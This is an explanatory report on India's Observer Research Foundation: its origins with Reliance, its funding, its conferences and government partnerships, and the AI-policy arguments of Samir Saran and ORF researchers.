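# The Observer Research Foundation, Samir Saran and India's AI policy debate

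## What ORF is, who leads it and who pays for it

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi, founded in September 1990. It has about 120 staff and works on foreign policy, security, economics, climate and technology. Its president, Samir Saran, writes and speaks about how artificial intelligence shifts power between states and companies. Several of his colleagues work on AI full time or nearly full time.

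A think tank studies public policy and tries to get its conclusions to policymakers. Its staff write papers and newspaper articles, brief officials, and hold meetings for ministers, executives and academics. In ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), the chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, says it produced over 2,000 short articles and 200 long research papers in one year. There are long-standing reasons to doubt that such work influences policy in India. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for area studies, note that since Jawaharlal Nehru's time prime ministers have largely made foreign policy themselves and left the foreign ministry to carry it out. Think tanks had little say, apart from a very few prominent individuals, though the researchers see this starting to change in the 2000s.

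Three terms recur in the Indian debate on AI. "Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. A middle power is an influential state that is not a superpower, and in discussions of AI the superpowers are the United States and China. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build services. India's Aadhaar identity numbers and UPI payments are the usual examples.

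Much of the debate has also centred on a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, inviting governments and companies to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The next two were in Seoul and Paris, and India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

### From a newspaper to a foundation

ORF began with the wish of Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance Industries, to own a newspaper. *Readiness and Reliance*, Urvashi Sarkar's 2019 investigation for the Indian long-form magazine *The Caravan*, starts in 1986, when the *Indian Express* ran articles alleging that Reliance had manipulated its own share price, evaded duties and exceeded the limits of a manufacturing licence. Ambani wanted to answer in print. In late 1988 his son-in-law bought a struggling Bombay weekly, *Commerce*, which became the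 *Observer of Business and Politics* in December 1989. The first editor left within months to advise the new prime minister, V.P. Singh, whose government was not friendly to Reliance. Ambani replaced him with a man he trusted, R.K. Mishra, the editor-in-chief of another paper, *The Patriot*.

The foundation followed in September 1990, with Reliance's support. It shared a name and people with the newspaper. Mishra later became ORF's chairman, according to a former colleague of his at *The Patriot* in Counterview's *Why is Al Jazeera refusing to say who* (2024), a blog post and a weaker source than the magazine. Baljit Kapoor, a founder member who is still a trustee, had joined the Observer newspaper group as a senior vice president in November 1989, according to ORF's trustees page.

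One can only guess what Ambani wanted from a think tank. The best clue in The Caravan is an interview he had given to *India Today* some years earlier, before ORF existed. Asked how he managed the world outside his company, he answered, "The most important external environment is the Government of India," and explained that one had to sell one's ideas to it. He was talking about business in general, but his answer fairly describes what a policy institute can do for a company.

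ORF has since grown, and now has centres in Mumbai, Kolkata and Chennai as well as its New Delhi headquarters. The Kolkata centre specialises in data-heavy policy research, and the Mumbai centre runs a programme that takes policy discussions into schools and colleges. Sarkar recalls in *Think tanks in India and the United States* that ORF once aspired to be the "Indian Brookings", after the Washington institution.

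ORF now has two foreign affiliates. The American one started in September 2019 as a "US Initiative" under Dhruva Jaishankar, the son of India's external affairs minister, according to *Jaishankar's son Dhruva joins ORF as head of US initiative*, a report by the news agency IANS in The Quint. In 2020 it became ORF America, a separate non-profit in Washington. InfluenceWatch's *Observer Research Foundation America* lists its 2023 revenue as about $2.55 million and its expenses as nearly $3 million. ORF America and ORF jointly run a U.S.-India AI Fellowship Program for work on AI research and policy. The newer affiliate, ORF Middle East, opened in Dubai in 2024.

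### Saran and the technology staff

Saran trained as an electrical and electronics engineer at the Manipal Institute of Technology in India, took a master's degree in media studies at the London School of Economics, and completed doctoral studies at the Global Sustainability Institute in Britain. He worked in corporate communications at Reliance Industries before joining ORF. An older Skoll Foundation biography, *Samir Saran*, lists him as a vice president in charge of outreach and business development (partnerships and income). By January 2020 he was president, and he now also sits on the board of trustees.

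By ORF's description, Saran, as president, leads the foundation's centres in fundraising, research projects, conference design and outreach. He is also founder and president of RPIF (the Raisina Platforms and Ideas Forum, according to ORF's staff list), which administers the Raisina Dialogue, India's annual conference on geopolitics. He founded CyFy, ORF's conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, and is a director of ORF America. ORF Middle East's *Samir Saran* confirms that he is president of the Dubai affiliate too. Saran therefore has a large influence on what ORF studies, whom it invites and who funds it. Heads of think tanks commonly do all of these things, and it is not improper, but ORF does not separate its research agenda from its fundraising.

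An undated biography, the NCU School of Business' *Dr. Samir Saran*, lists Saran as a board member of Microsoft's Digital Peace Now Initiative, a campaign about conflict in cyberspace. His current ORF biography omits that post.

Below him, the most senior person on technology is Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president. ORF's staff list gives his subject as the role of technology and innovation in diplomacy and statecraft. Chaudhuri became director of Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, in 2018. The Carnegie Endowment's page *Rudra Chaudhuri* now describes him as the centre's former director. At Carnegie India, he and his team convened the Global Technology Summit with India's foreign ministry. The summit was arguably the closest thing to a rival that ORF's own technology conferences had.

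Sameer Patil directs the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, according to ORF. Its subjects include new weapons technology, cybersecurity cooperation, US-China technological competition, and rules for AI and data protection. He succeeded Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, who was director at the time of the 2024 annual report, when Patil was deputy director of the Mumbai office. Anirban Sarma, formerly deputy director in Kolkata, directs the Digital Societies Initiative, according to ORF's staff list. He co-wrote a recent book about technology and power with Saran, and ORF's 2023 report on AI governance in India with Prateek Tripathi and Amoha Basrur. Siddharth Yadav works on technology at ORF Middle East.

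Trisha Ray, whose ORF papers on AI are still read, was part of an earlier team and should not be counted as a current fellow. ORF published her paper on cyber mercenaries in September 2023, but the faculty list in the 2024 annual report does not include her.

### The money

In August 2015 the *Hindustan Times* reported that Reliance had supplied 95% of ORF's budget until 2009, and estimated that the share had since fallen to about 65% as ORF raised money from government, foreign foundations and others. That estimate is now more than eleven years old but is still repeated, sometimes inaccurately. The 2024 post on Counterview, for example, claims that Reliance owns 65% of ORF's "stakes", but a foundation doesn't have ownership stakes.

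There seems to be no newer public figure for Reliance's share. The contents page of ORF's 2024 annual report lists no accounts. The American affiliate, ORF America, is more open and posts tax filings and audited statements for every year from 2021 to 2024 on its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* page.

Foreign money is easier to trace because ORF publishes each receipt with its date and donor. Indian non-profits need the government's permission to take such money under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. ORF's *Foreign contributions received* covers April 2015 to March 2026. The receipts for the last twelve months total about 295 million rupees, or roughly $3.3 million. The Gates Foundation gave 65% of that. Much smaller amounts came from the MacArthur Foundation, the German foundation Mercator, RF Catalytic Capital (a charitable funding vehicle that the Rockefeller Foundation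 created), and the British, American and other governments.

Technology companies have given less over time. In the year to March 2020, Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Netflix, Twitter and Salesforce together provided about 43 million rupees, around a sixth of ORF's foreign income. In the year to March 2026 the only one left among the donors was Google, with 4.3 million rupees, or 1.4%. The totals for the companies closest to AI look like this:

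| Company | Total in the list (million rupees) | First and last payments |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 89.8 | December 2018, December 2022 |
| Microsoft | 59.0 | July 2015, December 2024 |
| Google | 29.4 | November 2015, May 2025 |
| Qualcomm | 4.9 | March 2024 (one payment) |

On these numbers, ORF does not appear to depend on American technology companies for its funding. But the list leaves out Indian donors, including Reliance, and whatever ORF America raises in the United States. It presumably also leaves out any conference sponsorship that goes to RPIF instead of ORF.

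The list gives no purposes either, so most of the money cannot be matched to a subject. The one payment that can be matched is 4.5 million rupees, which ORF received from the MacArthur Foundation on 4 February 2026, the month of the AI Impact Summit. The foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* records a 2026 grant of $50,000, almost exactly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time, for a policy brief on "artificial intelligence for inclusion" and related activities. MacArthur's four earlier grants, of $500,000 each, were for climate finance.

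Foreign governments have been steady donors to ORF, and China's donations proved awkward. In June 2020, while Indian and Chinese troops were in a stand-off in Ladakh, Singh (2020) pointed out in *ORF too got China fund* that the Chinese consulate in Kolkata had given ORF 17.6 million rupees in 2016 and 2017. He had found the payments in a list published by ORF itself.

This foreign income partly offsets Reliance's influence, but ORF depends on the government's goodwill for permission to receive it. Replacing some of Reliance's money with foreign money has therefore not obviously made ORF freer to criticise the government. Aakar Patel, who chairs Amnesty International's board in India, told the German broadcaster DW that the government has "weaponized" the foreign contributions law against civil society. DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* contrasts the organisations under pressure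 with ORF, which has had no such trouble and is close to the foreign policy establishment.

### The Caravan's criticism, and why it bears on AI

Sarkar's 2019 investigation is the fullest published case against ORF's independence. She argued that ORF remained tied to Reliance financially and operationally. She portrayed it as a source of comfortable positions for retired officials and professionals, and alleged that many of them had earlier done Reliance favours. She also questioned whether Saran was fit to lead ORF, since he had come from corporate communications and, in her account, was not a subject expert and had not done formal research. In a follow-up in The Caravan, *Parent Entity* (2020), she called Reliance by far ORF's largest donor over the years and wrote that ORF had spent nearly three decades influencing government policy behind the scenes.

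ORF responds to this criticism by saying it is independent. In the mission statement in its annual report, it promises "non-partisan, independent, and well-researched insights" to decision-makers in government, business and elsewhere. This assurance would be more convincing if accounts accompanied it.

The attack on Saran's credentials is the weakest of the charges. He has doctoral training and has published five books, though his official biography gives no date for the doctorate. More importantly, ORF describes his job as largely raising money, building partnerships and designing events, and a career in corporate communications is decent preparation for that.

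The charge about operations is much stronger, because anyone can check part of it. ORF's honorary treasurer, Jagannatha Kumar, is the chief executive of Reliance Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm. Another trustee, B. Srinivasan, is chief of staff in the chairman's office at Reliance Industries and runs the group's corporate communications. ORF's current page lists him as a trustee, but the 2024 annual report does not. Of the eight trustees on the current page, two hold senior posts in the Reliance group and a third, Saran, used to work for it. Reliance's presence on the board has grown recently, whatever has happened to its share of the budget since 2015.

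This matters for AI policy mainly because Reliance, once mostly a polyester and oil company, is now building a large AI business. In August 2025 Mukesh Ambani, Dhirubhai's son and the present chairman, announced a subsidiary called Reliance Intelligence, which is to build very large AI data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat and sell AI services across India. Google is a partner in computing, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, is a partner in a joint venture to sell AI tools to businesses. Reliance also owns Jio, India's biggest mobile network, through which it can offer AI products to hundreds of millions of customers.

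A company in that position has a stake in most of the questions that Indian AI policy has to settle, including how much public money goes into computing capacity, where companies must store Indian data, how cheaply data centres get power and land, and on what terms American firms may operate. ORF's researchers write about the same questions. Readers of an ORF paper that calls for more computing capacity in India ought to know that Reliance, ORF's largest historical donor, is building that capacity. The paper may still well be right, and plenty of people with no link to Reliance would agree with it.

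## ORF's conferences and its ties to the Indian government

Much of ORF's contact with the Indian government takes place at conferences, which let a think tank affect policy even if nobody reads its papers. The organiser chooses the subjects and words the questions, which gives it a large say in what the speakers argue about and what they take for granted. It also picks the speakers, and can put a company's policy chief on a panel with the official who regulates the company. It can close some sessions to the public so that officials can talk without worrying about the press, and it can publish related material afterwards. Wikipedia's *Raisina Dialogue*, on ORF's best-known conference, lists a collection of commentaries by prominent speakers and delegates (the *Raisina Files*), a defence primer and several policy reports.

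When a minister appears at an ORF event, it is evidence that ORF has access to people in power. To say that ORF has influence is a much stronger claim, because it means the government decided something differently because of ORF. In its 2024 annual report, ORF says that it "continued to assert its influence on policy and global discourse", but the efforts it names in the same passage are a Raisina roundtable in Tokyo and closer ties with the Global South, neither of which shows that ORF changed a government decision.

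### CyFy

CyFy, Saran's technology conference, began in 2013. Digital Watch's *Cyfy 2015* (2015), a notice for the third edition, calls it South Asia's biggest internet policy conference and reports that the previous year's edition drew over 55 speakers from 12 countries and 350 attendees. The subjects were surveillance, freedom of expression and the rules states should follow online. By October 2022 the conference had grown to about 150 speakers from 37 countries, according to ThePrint's *ORF's 3-day conference kickstarts in New Delhi with digital future* (2022).

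Technology companies supplied co-chairs as well as speakers for ORF's conferences. ORF's *CyFy 2018 Agenda* (2018) lists Saran as chair and Mahima Kaul, then Twitter's director of public policy for India and South Asia, as one of his three co-chairs. The first keynote speaker, on data and governance, was the head of the research centre at Jio, Reliance's mobile network. ORF's *Agenda* for another year lists a co-chair from the government affairs staff of Salesforce, an American software company. Twitter and Salesforce were also ORF donors. Co-chair is a generous title for someone whose job is to represent a company to governments, but the agendas do not show what a co-chair decided, so it would be going too far to say that the companies bought a say in the programme.

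Other partners supported single sessions. In its first year as a partner, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), a German political foundation, supported a panel on online influence operations, according to KAS's *CyFy India*.

After the 2017 edition of CyFy, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech in the United States, judged from the choice of speakers that India was keener to hear Western views than to promote its own. That criticism fits the 2022 edition less well, because its panels included speakers from Bhutan, Morocco, Kenya, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, though there were still many Americans and Europeans.

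The closed sessions dealt with some of the most sensitive subjects. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, records that it took part in an invite-only discussion in 2017 of encryption and whether it meant the end of surveillance. The agenda with the Salesforce co-chair includes a by-invitation "Track 1.5" dialogue between India and the countries of South-East Asia. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet with people from outside government, so that each side can try out ideas without committing itself. Saran has also co-convened an India-US dialogue of this kind on cyber issues, according to his biography at the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. If ORF has changed officials' minds on technology, it may well have done so in sessions like these, but outsiders can see only the titles.

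AI came into the CyFy programme slowly and mostly through security. The list of themes in the year KAS joined includes "Algorithms and inclusion". An attendee from a security company, writing in Palo Alto Networks' *CyFy* (2018), mentions AI as one of several new technologies that affect how well people can manage cyber risk. By 2022 AI had a panel of its own. In the programme, ORF's *Conform or #Cancel* (2022), the organisers noted that more than 160 sets of ethical principles for AI had already been published, and asked whether such declarations were "just theatre to evade governance and accountability for AI harms". The listed speakers were a British professor, an analyst from an American research centre, the head of a women's AI network and a Swiss official. None came from an AI company or an Indian ministry, either of which would have had more to answer for. The programme also included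 a panel on machine learning in cyberattacks and a short talk on AI in the justice system.

The most powerful guests at the 2022 edition mostly appeared in one-to-one conversations. Saran opened the conference in conversation with Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and later interviewed Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for electronics and information technology. He also interviewed senior executives of YouTube and Meta India. Sameer Patil, who co-chaired that year, interviewed a Microsoft vice president. This format is comfortable for guests because they face no rival on stage, and how much they are challenged depends largely on the interviewer.

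Jagannatha Kumar, the Reliance Foundation's chief executive and ORF's treasurer, also spoke, on a panel about start-ups. Rohit Bansal, Reliance's group head of communications, moderated a late-evening session on surveillance by governments and companies. He was an odd choice for that session because the Reliance group includes Jio, a telecom company.

The 2022 programme also included a panel on how to put digital public infrastructure on the agenda of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, whose presidency India was about to take over. India did so in 2023, but it is hard to show that ORF influenced the decision. India had been building its identity and payments systems for over a decade, and the organisers' own note for the panel started from the premise that India was "a leader on this subject". ORF was more likely helping to spread an idea the government already held.

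That edition ran from 26 to 28 October 2022 and appears to have been the last, although a biography of Saran at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still describes CyFy as annual. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a subject for heads of government. ORF remained active in technology, with 22 events ahead of the AI Impact Summit, but it seems to have moved the subject into meetings that it runs with the state.

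### The Raisina Dialogue

The Raisina Dialogue is the most important of those meetings. ORF and the Ministry of External Affairs launched it in 2016, and it soon attracted presidents, prime ministers and military chiefs. In the 2020 article in The Caravan, Sarkar writes that ORF carried a large share of the cost and the organising, while the ministry contributed its official standing and some money. In this account, ORF got a more prominent platform than it had ever had, and the government got to look good in front of influential foreigners. Sarkar objects that Reliance, which has every reason to want the government's favour, was paying for much of this through ORF and that hardly anyone mentioned it.

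India's Ministry of External Affairs gave ORF 8 million rupees, or about $120,000 at the time, for the Dialogue in the financial year 2016–17, according to a ministry spending list. It gave the same amount that year to another think tank, the India Foundation, for a conference on the Indian Ocean, and smaller sums to three more institutes for their own events. ORF stood out from the others because its conference did so well.

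It is unclear when RPIF, Saran's other organisation, took over running the Dialogue. ORF gave the 2024 edition a chapter in its own annual report. ORF's *Conference Booklet* (2025), for the edition of 17–19 March 2025, has ORF's postal address at the front, an ORF email address for corrections and a message from the foreign minister. A delegate that year would reasonably have thought that ORF was running the event. Saran is president of both organisations, so the change leaves him in charge. Its main effect is probably on which organisation's accounts the sponsorship money passes through.

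Indian politicians talk about the Dialogue as a national asset. In August 2023 India's Parliamentary Standing Committee on External Affairs presented a report on foreign policy planning and the role of think tanks, with an annex listing the conferences and studies that the Ministry of External Affairs had organised with them. According to the Lokmat Times, the committee singled out the Dialogue as a global benchmark for reflecting Indian thinking and wanted the ministry to raise all such forums to a level where the rest of the world would aspire to take part. In December 2024 Vivek Tankha, an opposition Congress member of the upper house, asked the ministry whether it planned more flagship events of this type to match the Munich Security Conference and Singapore's Shangri-La Dialogue (Ministry of External Affairs, *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy*, 2024).

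The committee praised ORF highly for telling foreigners what India thinks, rather than for changing Indian thinking. A think tank that parliament values as a showcase also has a reason to be careful about how much criticism of the government it puts on the main stage.

### The Technology Dialogue and Carnegie India's summit

ORF's newest joint project with the government in this field is the Technology Dialogue, whose third edition ended in Bengaluru at the start of December 2026. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science and technology, convened it. According to IANS's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026), the office worked with the foreign ministry, the Indian Institute of Science, ORF and Global Innovation Square. Nobody has published how the partners divided the work. Presumably the ministry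 brought diplomats, the institute scientists, and ORF its foreign contacts and long experience of running events.

Over three days the participants discussed AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology, brain technology and space. Speakers from France, Denmark, Britain, Malaysia and India talked about jointly developing "sovereign" technologies, which a country can control for itself, and about supply chains they could trust. Another session covered safeguards on AI models together with oversight of DNA synthesis, automated laboratories and autonomous systems. It makes sense to discuss these together because AI models can now help design biological molecules, and the firms and laboratories that make DNA to order can stop a dangerous design from being made.

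The session with the clearest diplomatic purpose was a roundtable between India and Switzerland on public AI infrastructure. The two sides discussed how to combine their strengths to widen access to AI infrastructure, how to build safeguards into it, and which joint initiatives they might present in Geneva, which will host the next global AI summit in 2027. If they announce a joint project there, the roundtable will be a plausible place to look for its origin, and finding out whether ORF or a government body proposed it would be a rare test of ORF's influence. The only account so far is an official statement, on which IANS based its report. It lists the topics but no decisions, and it does not separate ORF's contribution from anyone else's.

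ORF wrote CyFy's programme and ministers came as its guests, whereas a government office convened the Bengaluru meeting and ORF was one of four collaborators. ORF has moved closer to the people who make technology policy, but has probably given up some of its freedom to choose the questions. For example, it would be harder to get three public institutions to approve a panel on whether AI ethics is theatre.

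Carnegie India also co-hosts a conference with the same ministry, the Global Technology Summit, which covers many of the same topics, including AI, digital public infrastructure and the geopolitics of technology. Carnegie Endowment's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2024) describes the ninth edition, which took place in New Delhi from 10 to 12 April 2025. Only the last two days had public sessions, and Carnegie put recordings of the discussions online.

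The ministry also partnered with a centre that belongs to a Washington institution and has no tie to Reliance's board, which counts against treating such a partnership as proof that ORF is a government mouthpiece. ORF does stand out for the number of these partnerships it holds at once.

### The foreign minister and his son

The best-known complaint about ORF's closeness to the government concerns S. Jaishankar, who became foreign minister in May 2019, and his son Dhruva. The Lowy Institute's *Dhruva Jaishankar* lists the son as executive director of ORF America.

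Sarkar had first asked Dhruva about a possible conflict of interest in 2017, when he was a fellow at another think tank, Brookings India, and his father was foreign secretary, the ministry's top civil servant. Dhruva replied that he kept a "firewall" between his professional and personal lives. As an example, he said Brookings India was the only major Indian foreign policy think tank where the foreign secretary had not spoken or appeared.

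Three years later, Sarkar described in The Caravan what happened after Dhruva joined ORF in 2019. In January 2020 his father appeared as minister at an ORF event to launch a book that Saran had co-written. Father and son spoke at the Raisina Dialogue the same month. In September the minister published a book, and ORF hosted an online discussion of it between him and Saran. Sarkar concluded that the firewall was crumbling, if it still existed at all.

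She is right by the test that Dhruva himself proposed in 2017. His reply was about Brookings India and does not help ORF, and ORF's general promise of independence does not address her point either. But the Dialogue was more than three years old when ORF hired him, so his job cannot explain the partnership. A foreign minister could also hardly stay away from a conference that his own ministry co-hosts. Sarkar's list consists of two book launches and a conference, not contracts or policy decisions. These events are strong evidence that ORF has access to the minister, but they do not show whether the family tie has ever changed what the ministry does or what ORF is willing to publish about the ministry. A published rule on how the ministry handles its dealings with ORF would settle some of the doubt.

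### The democracy index

*Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative*, a March 2025 openDemocracy investigation, makes a more serious allegation, that the government already had an answer in mind when it gave ORF a task.

In March 2021 Freedom House, an American watchdog, lowered India from "free" to "partly free", and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classed it as an "electoral autocracy". Ministers dismissed the downgrades in public, but officials had been worrying privately about such scores for some time. In an internal presentation in 2020, the finance ministry warned that the scores feed into governance indicators used by credit-rating agencies, and so could raise India's borrowing costs. Indian diplomats then approached the Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research company that publishes a yearly Democracy Index, and offered to supply data, but its economist politely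 refused.

openDemocracy reports that the Indian government started work on its own democracy index in early 2023 and assigned it to ORF. A senior official told the reporter that the aim was to create a homegrown alternative to Western ratings.

This claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The reporter had internal documents for much of the earlier story, and they make the government's motive clear, but the only source for ORF's part is one unnamed official. The article has no reply from ORF or the foreign ministry, and it does not describe a finished index.

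There would be nothing wrong with an Indian democracy index. The existing ones can fairly be criticised for relying heavily on expert opinion, and a rival with an open method could be useful. The problem is that the government wanted a better score, failed to get its data into someone else's index and then, on this account, turned to ORF, a think tank it already worked with and one that would have known what result its client wanted.

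If the official was telling the truth, this is a clear case of the government influencing ORF. It would also be a reason for caution about ORF's regular assessments of India's progress in AI, since the government is keen for the world to see India as a leader in the field.

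## What Saran and his colleagues argue about AI and power

Saran worries most that a few very large technology companies will control AI while countries like India supply the data and follow rules made elsewhere. ORF's staff share that worry but write more about what India should build, and they do not always agree with him or with each other.

### The 2023 essay

In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Muñiz and Saran (2023), in *AI, democracy and the global order*, argued that regulating AI would take several international agreements. Manuel Muñiz is the provost of IE University in Spain. The argument runs roughly like this:

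1. AI will change who holds power in the world, through war, trade, surveillance and public opinion.
2. Diplomats have usually left technology to specialised ministries, much as they once left climate change to scientists.
3. No single ministry can handle effects that are so broad and that cross borders.
4. Governments should therefore make AI a central subject of diplomacy and negotiate agreements on each of the main dangers.

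The authors then listed the agreements they wanted. Most still do not exist in the form they had in mind.

| Proposal in 2023 | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision | No ban, but UN talks in Geneva since 2014 |
| Agreements on cyberspace, especially attacks by autonomous bots | A UN convention of December 2024 on cybercrime, which leaves states' own operations largely alone |
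| Trade rules for technologies that help governments repress people or build up their armies | Export controls by individual countries |
| Fairer taxation of the digital economy | A 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax (the part on where digital giants pay tax has stalled) |
| A global framework for AI ethics | UNESCO's recommendation of 2021, which is not binding |
| A global Charter of Digital Rights | The UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, also not binding |

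Their list did not include the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted in May 2024. India took no part in the negotiations.

The essay's weakness is that it asks countries to give up technologies they expect to gain from, which they have little reason to do. India is a good example. Muñiz and Saran wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and they also wanted Western governments to treat India as a key partner in technology diplomacy. In December 2023 India was one of four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which did little more than ask the Secretary-General for a report. India argued that the subject belonged in the Geneva talks. Muñiz and Saran come closest to addressing this problem when they ask for "a reasonable accommodation of cultural and economic contexts and interests"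 in dealings with India. That might persuade India to negotiate, but it would not produce a ban.

### Second thoughts about ethics

Saran and Muñiz supported UNESCO's work on AI ethics in their 2023 essay. But a year later, in *Moving Horizons*, Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) called non-binding ethical principles "toothless" and titled their section on them "Ethics as Obfuscation of International Law". They also criticised the Council of Europe's treaty because it does not explicitly settle who is liable when AI does harm. CyFy's organisers had already asked in 2022 whether ethics declarations were theatre, so the 2023 essay, which had a European co-author and an international readership, may have been the exception.

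Saran and his colleagues argued in 2024 that the big American platforms have an advantage in AI because training a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. The platforms gathered data from their users in the social media years and could afford the data centres. A newcomer has to rent computing from the firms it hopes to compete with, which strengthens them further. Developing countries provide data, earn little from it and then have to follow regulations from Brussels, where companies do engage with officials. The law on liability is unsettled, and Saran and his colleagues suspect that some companies prefer it that way.

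Saran and his co-authors conclude that governments need "responsive" regulation, an older idea from legal scholarship. The regulator starts with advice and support and escalates to penalties for firms that do not cooperate. They combine this approach with an assessment of how likely and how severe each harm is.

Such a scheme needs a regulator who understands the firms well enough to know when to get tough. Shairee Malhotra, writing for ORF a few months later, judged that India had too little expertise and too few institutions working on the risks of AI. Saran and his colleagues sensibly call for regulators to develop technical skills, but if regulators still need to do that, India probably could not run the scheme soon.

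One of their examples is also weak. They object that Google's terms of service disclaim ownership of what its AI generates, and think this makes it unclear who is liable. But ownership and liability are separate legal questions, so a company that disclaims ownership of a text can still be liable for damage the text causes.

ORF has also published a more hopeful view of concentration. Batra (2025), in *Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'*, saw DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download, as a large change in who has access to AI. Saran and his co-authors had described the obstacles facing new companies as nearly insurmountable, which now looks too strong. But part of their argument still holds, because serving a downloaded model to millions of people takes a lot of computing power.

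### *GeoTechnoGraphy*

Saran's fullest statement of his own views is the book *GeoTechnoGraphy*, in which Saran and Sarma (2025) ask whether democracy can survive when a few technology giants hold so much power. CEBRI's *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review in a Brazilian journal, defines the title word as "a coalition between geography, technology, and society".

Saran and Sarma argue in their book that for most of history, people formed communities with those who lived near them, and states grew up to govern fixed territories. The internet lets people form communities across any distance while still living in one place under one government. Saran and Sarma call these communities "cloud societies". A handful of companies own the platforms where cloud societies meet, and the companies' algorithms choose what members see. The companies can therefore influence how people think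 of themselves and how they vote, and states struggle to hold them to account. Saran and Sarma conclude that states should regulate the companies and build shared digital infrastructure that gives smaller firms a fair chance.

One of the book's examples is #SaveAarey, a campaign to protect a wooded area of Mumbai where the authorities wanted a depot for metro trains. *Navigating the Nexus*, a review in a Hungarian journal, explains that the book uses the campaign to show that online groups can have real influence, although their ties are weaker than face-to-face ones (Doszpodné Polgár, 2026). In October 2019 the authorities felled about 2,000 trees within two days of winning in court, before the Supreme Court stopped them. A new state government then cancelled the depot, but its successor revived the plan in 2022, and trains now run from Aarey.

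The campaign illustrates the first half of the thesis well, because a local planning dispute became a national cause while remaining about one piece of land. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because courts and elected governments decided every stage of the dispute and the platforms' owners had no obvious part in it. Myanmar, which the book also covers, is much better evidence that platforms can do damage. Propaganda against the Rohingya minority spread there on social media, and Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

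The Brazilian reviewer's main objection is that the book sets states against technology companies, even though states funded the companies' technology and created the conditions for their growth. In the 2024 report, Saran and his co-authors do describe how American defence research led to the internet, but they argue that AI differs because so few firms have the data and computing power for it. Their argument explains why the companies are hard to dislodge, but not why the states that helped create them would now want to restrain them.

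Saran and Sarma hold up India's digital public infrastructure as a successful way to resist big technology companies, but UPI, its public payment system, did not prevent concentration. UPI made payments cheap and let many firms compete, yet in 2025 two apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handled about four-fifths of its payments.

Saran's emphasis has shifted here too. In 2023 he and Muñiz warned about "all-knowing states and corporations" with the power to repress citizens. Saran and Sarma criticise censorship in China and Russia, but their book mostly presents the state as the solution. An Indian reader might want more on the risks of relying on the state. According to the campaign group Access Now, authorities in India imposed 84 local internet shutdowns in 2024, more than in any other democracy.

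In *An 'Unputdownable' Guide to Digital Power*, an otherwise glowing review in the *Kashmir Reader*, Qadri complains that the authors rely too much on Samuel Huntington. Huntington was an American political scientist who argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the cold war would be between civilisations, such as the Western and the Islamic. Qadri also objects that calling borders irrelevant overlooks a dangerous slide into tribalism.

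The second objection is mistaken, since Saran and Sarma call the idea of an end to geography "laughable" on the first page of their introduction and discuss the new tribalism at length. The first is more interesting, because Huntington treated civilisations as centuries old and slow to change, whereas Saran and Sarma think that algorithms sort people into tribes, which would make those loyalties recent and open to change. If they do rely on Huntington, his view fits poorly with their theory.

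Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, endorsed the book as "timely" and "thought-provoking", according to *GeoTechnography*, a blog post from May 2025. Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority behind Aadhaar, also endorsed it. Endorsements prove little, but both men have a stake in the argument. Nilekani helped build the infrastructure the book recommends, and Ambani runs the Indian company best placed to gain if the government curbs American platforms, though he also has partnerships with two of them.

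### What ORF's staff say India needs

*India's AI Imperative* (Nandi, Chandola and Sarma, 2025) collects essays by ORF researchers on what India should do about AI. Saran neither edited nor contributed to it. The editors argue that AI could add greatly to India's growth, but that the United States and China dominate innovation and the European Union writes rules with effects far outside Europe. They conclude that India needs its own capabilities, and the volume names four basic ones. An earlier ORF paper, *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, called this approach "collaborative self-reliance", meaning that India should buy what the world market offers while building its own skills.

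**Computing power.** Anulekha Nandi compares the government's target of 10,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on, with Meta's plan for 600,000. Some experts think the government should leave such purchases to private companies because the chips become outdated quickly. Nandi replies that universities could not otherwise afford to train models and that public institutions learn by running the machines. She cites a language model project at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, which trained on a government computing centre's machines. She also acknowledges that AIRAWAT, the government's AI supercomputer, had recently lost data. Her estimate of $500,000 to $4.6 million for training a model like ChatGPT is too low, since OpenAI's chief executive had said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost over $100 million.

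**Data.** Basu Chandola points out that India's policies mostly open up the government's own data, while large companies keep theirs. He wants a public platform with good datasets in Indian languages, and a national office to manage government data. Some of this work predates the AI boom. His data policy timeline is an updated version of one he wrote for CyFy's 2022 journal, which Trisha Ray co-edited when she was at ORF.

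Sarma expects demand for AI workers in India to double to about 1.25 million by 2027. He recommends that companies help design university courses, that teachers get better training, and that courses cost less for poorer and rural students. He praises the investment in AI courses at Reliance's Jio Institute without mentioning Reliance's ties to ORF.

Nandi, Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty want one central body to coordinate and enforce AI rules, because responsibility is currently spread across many ministries and agencies.

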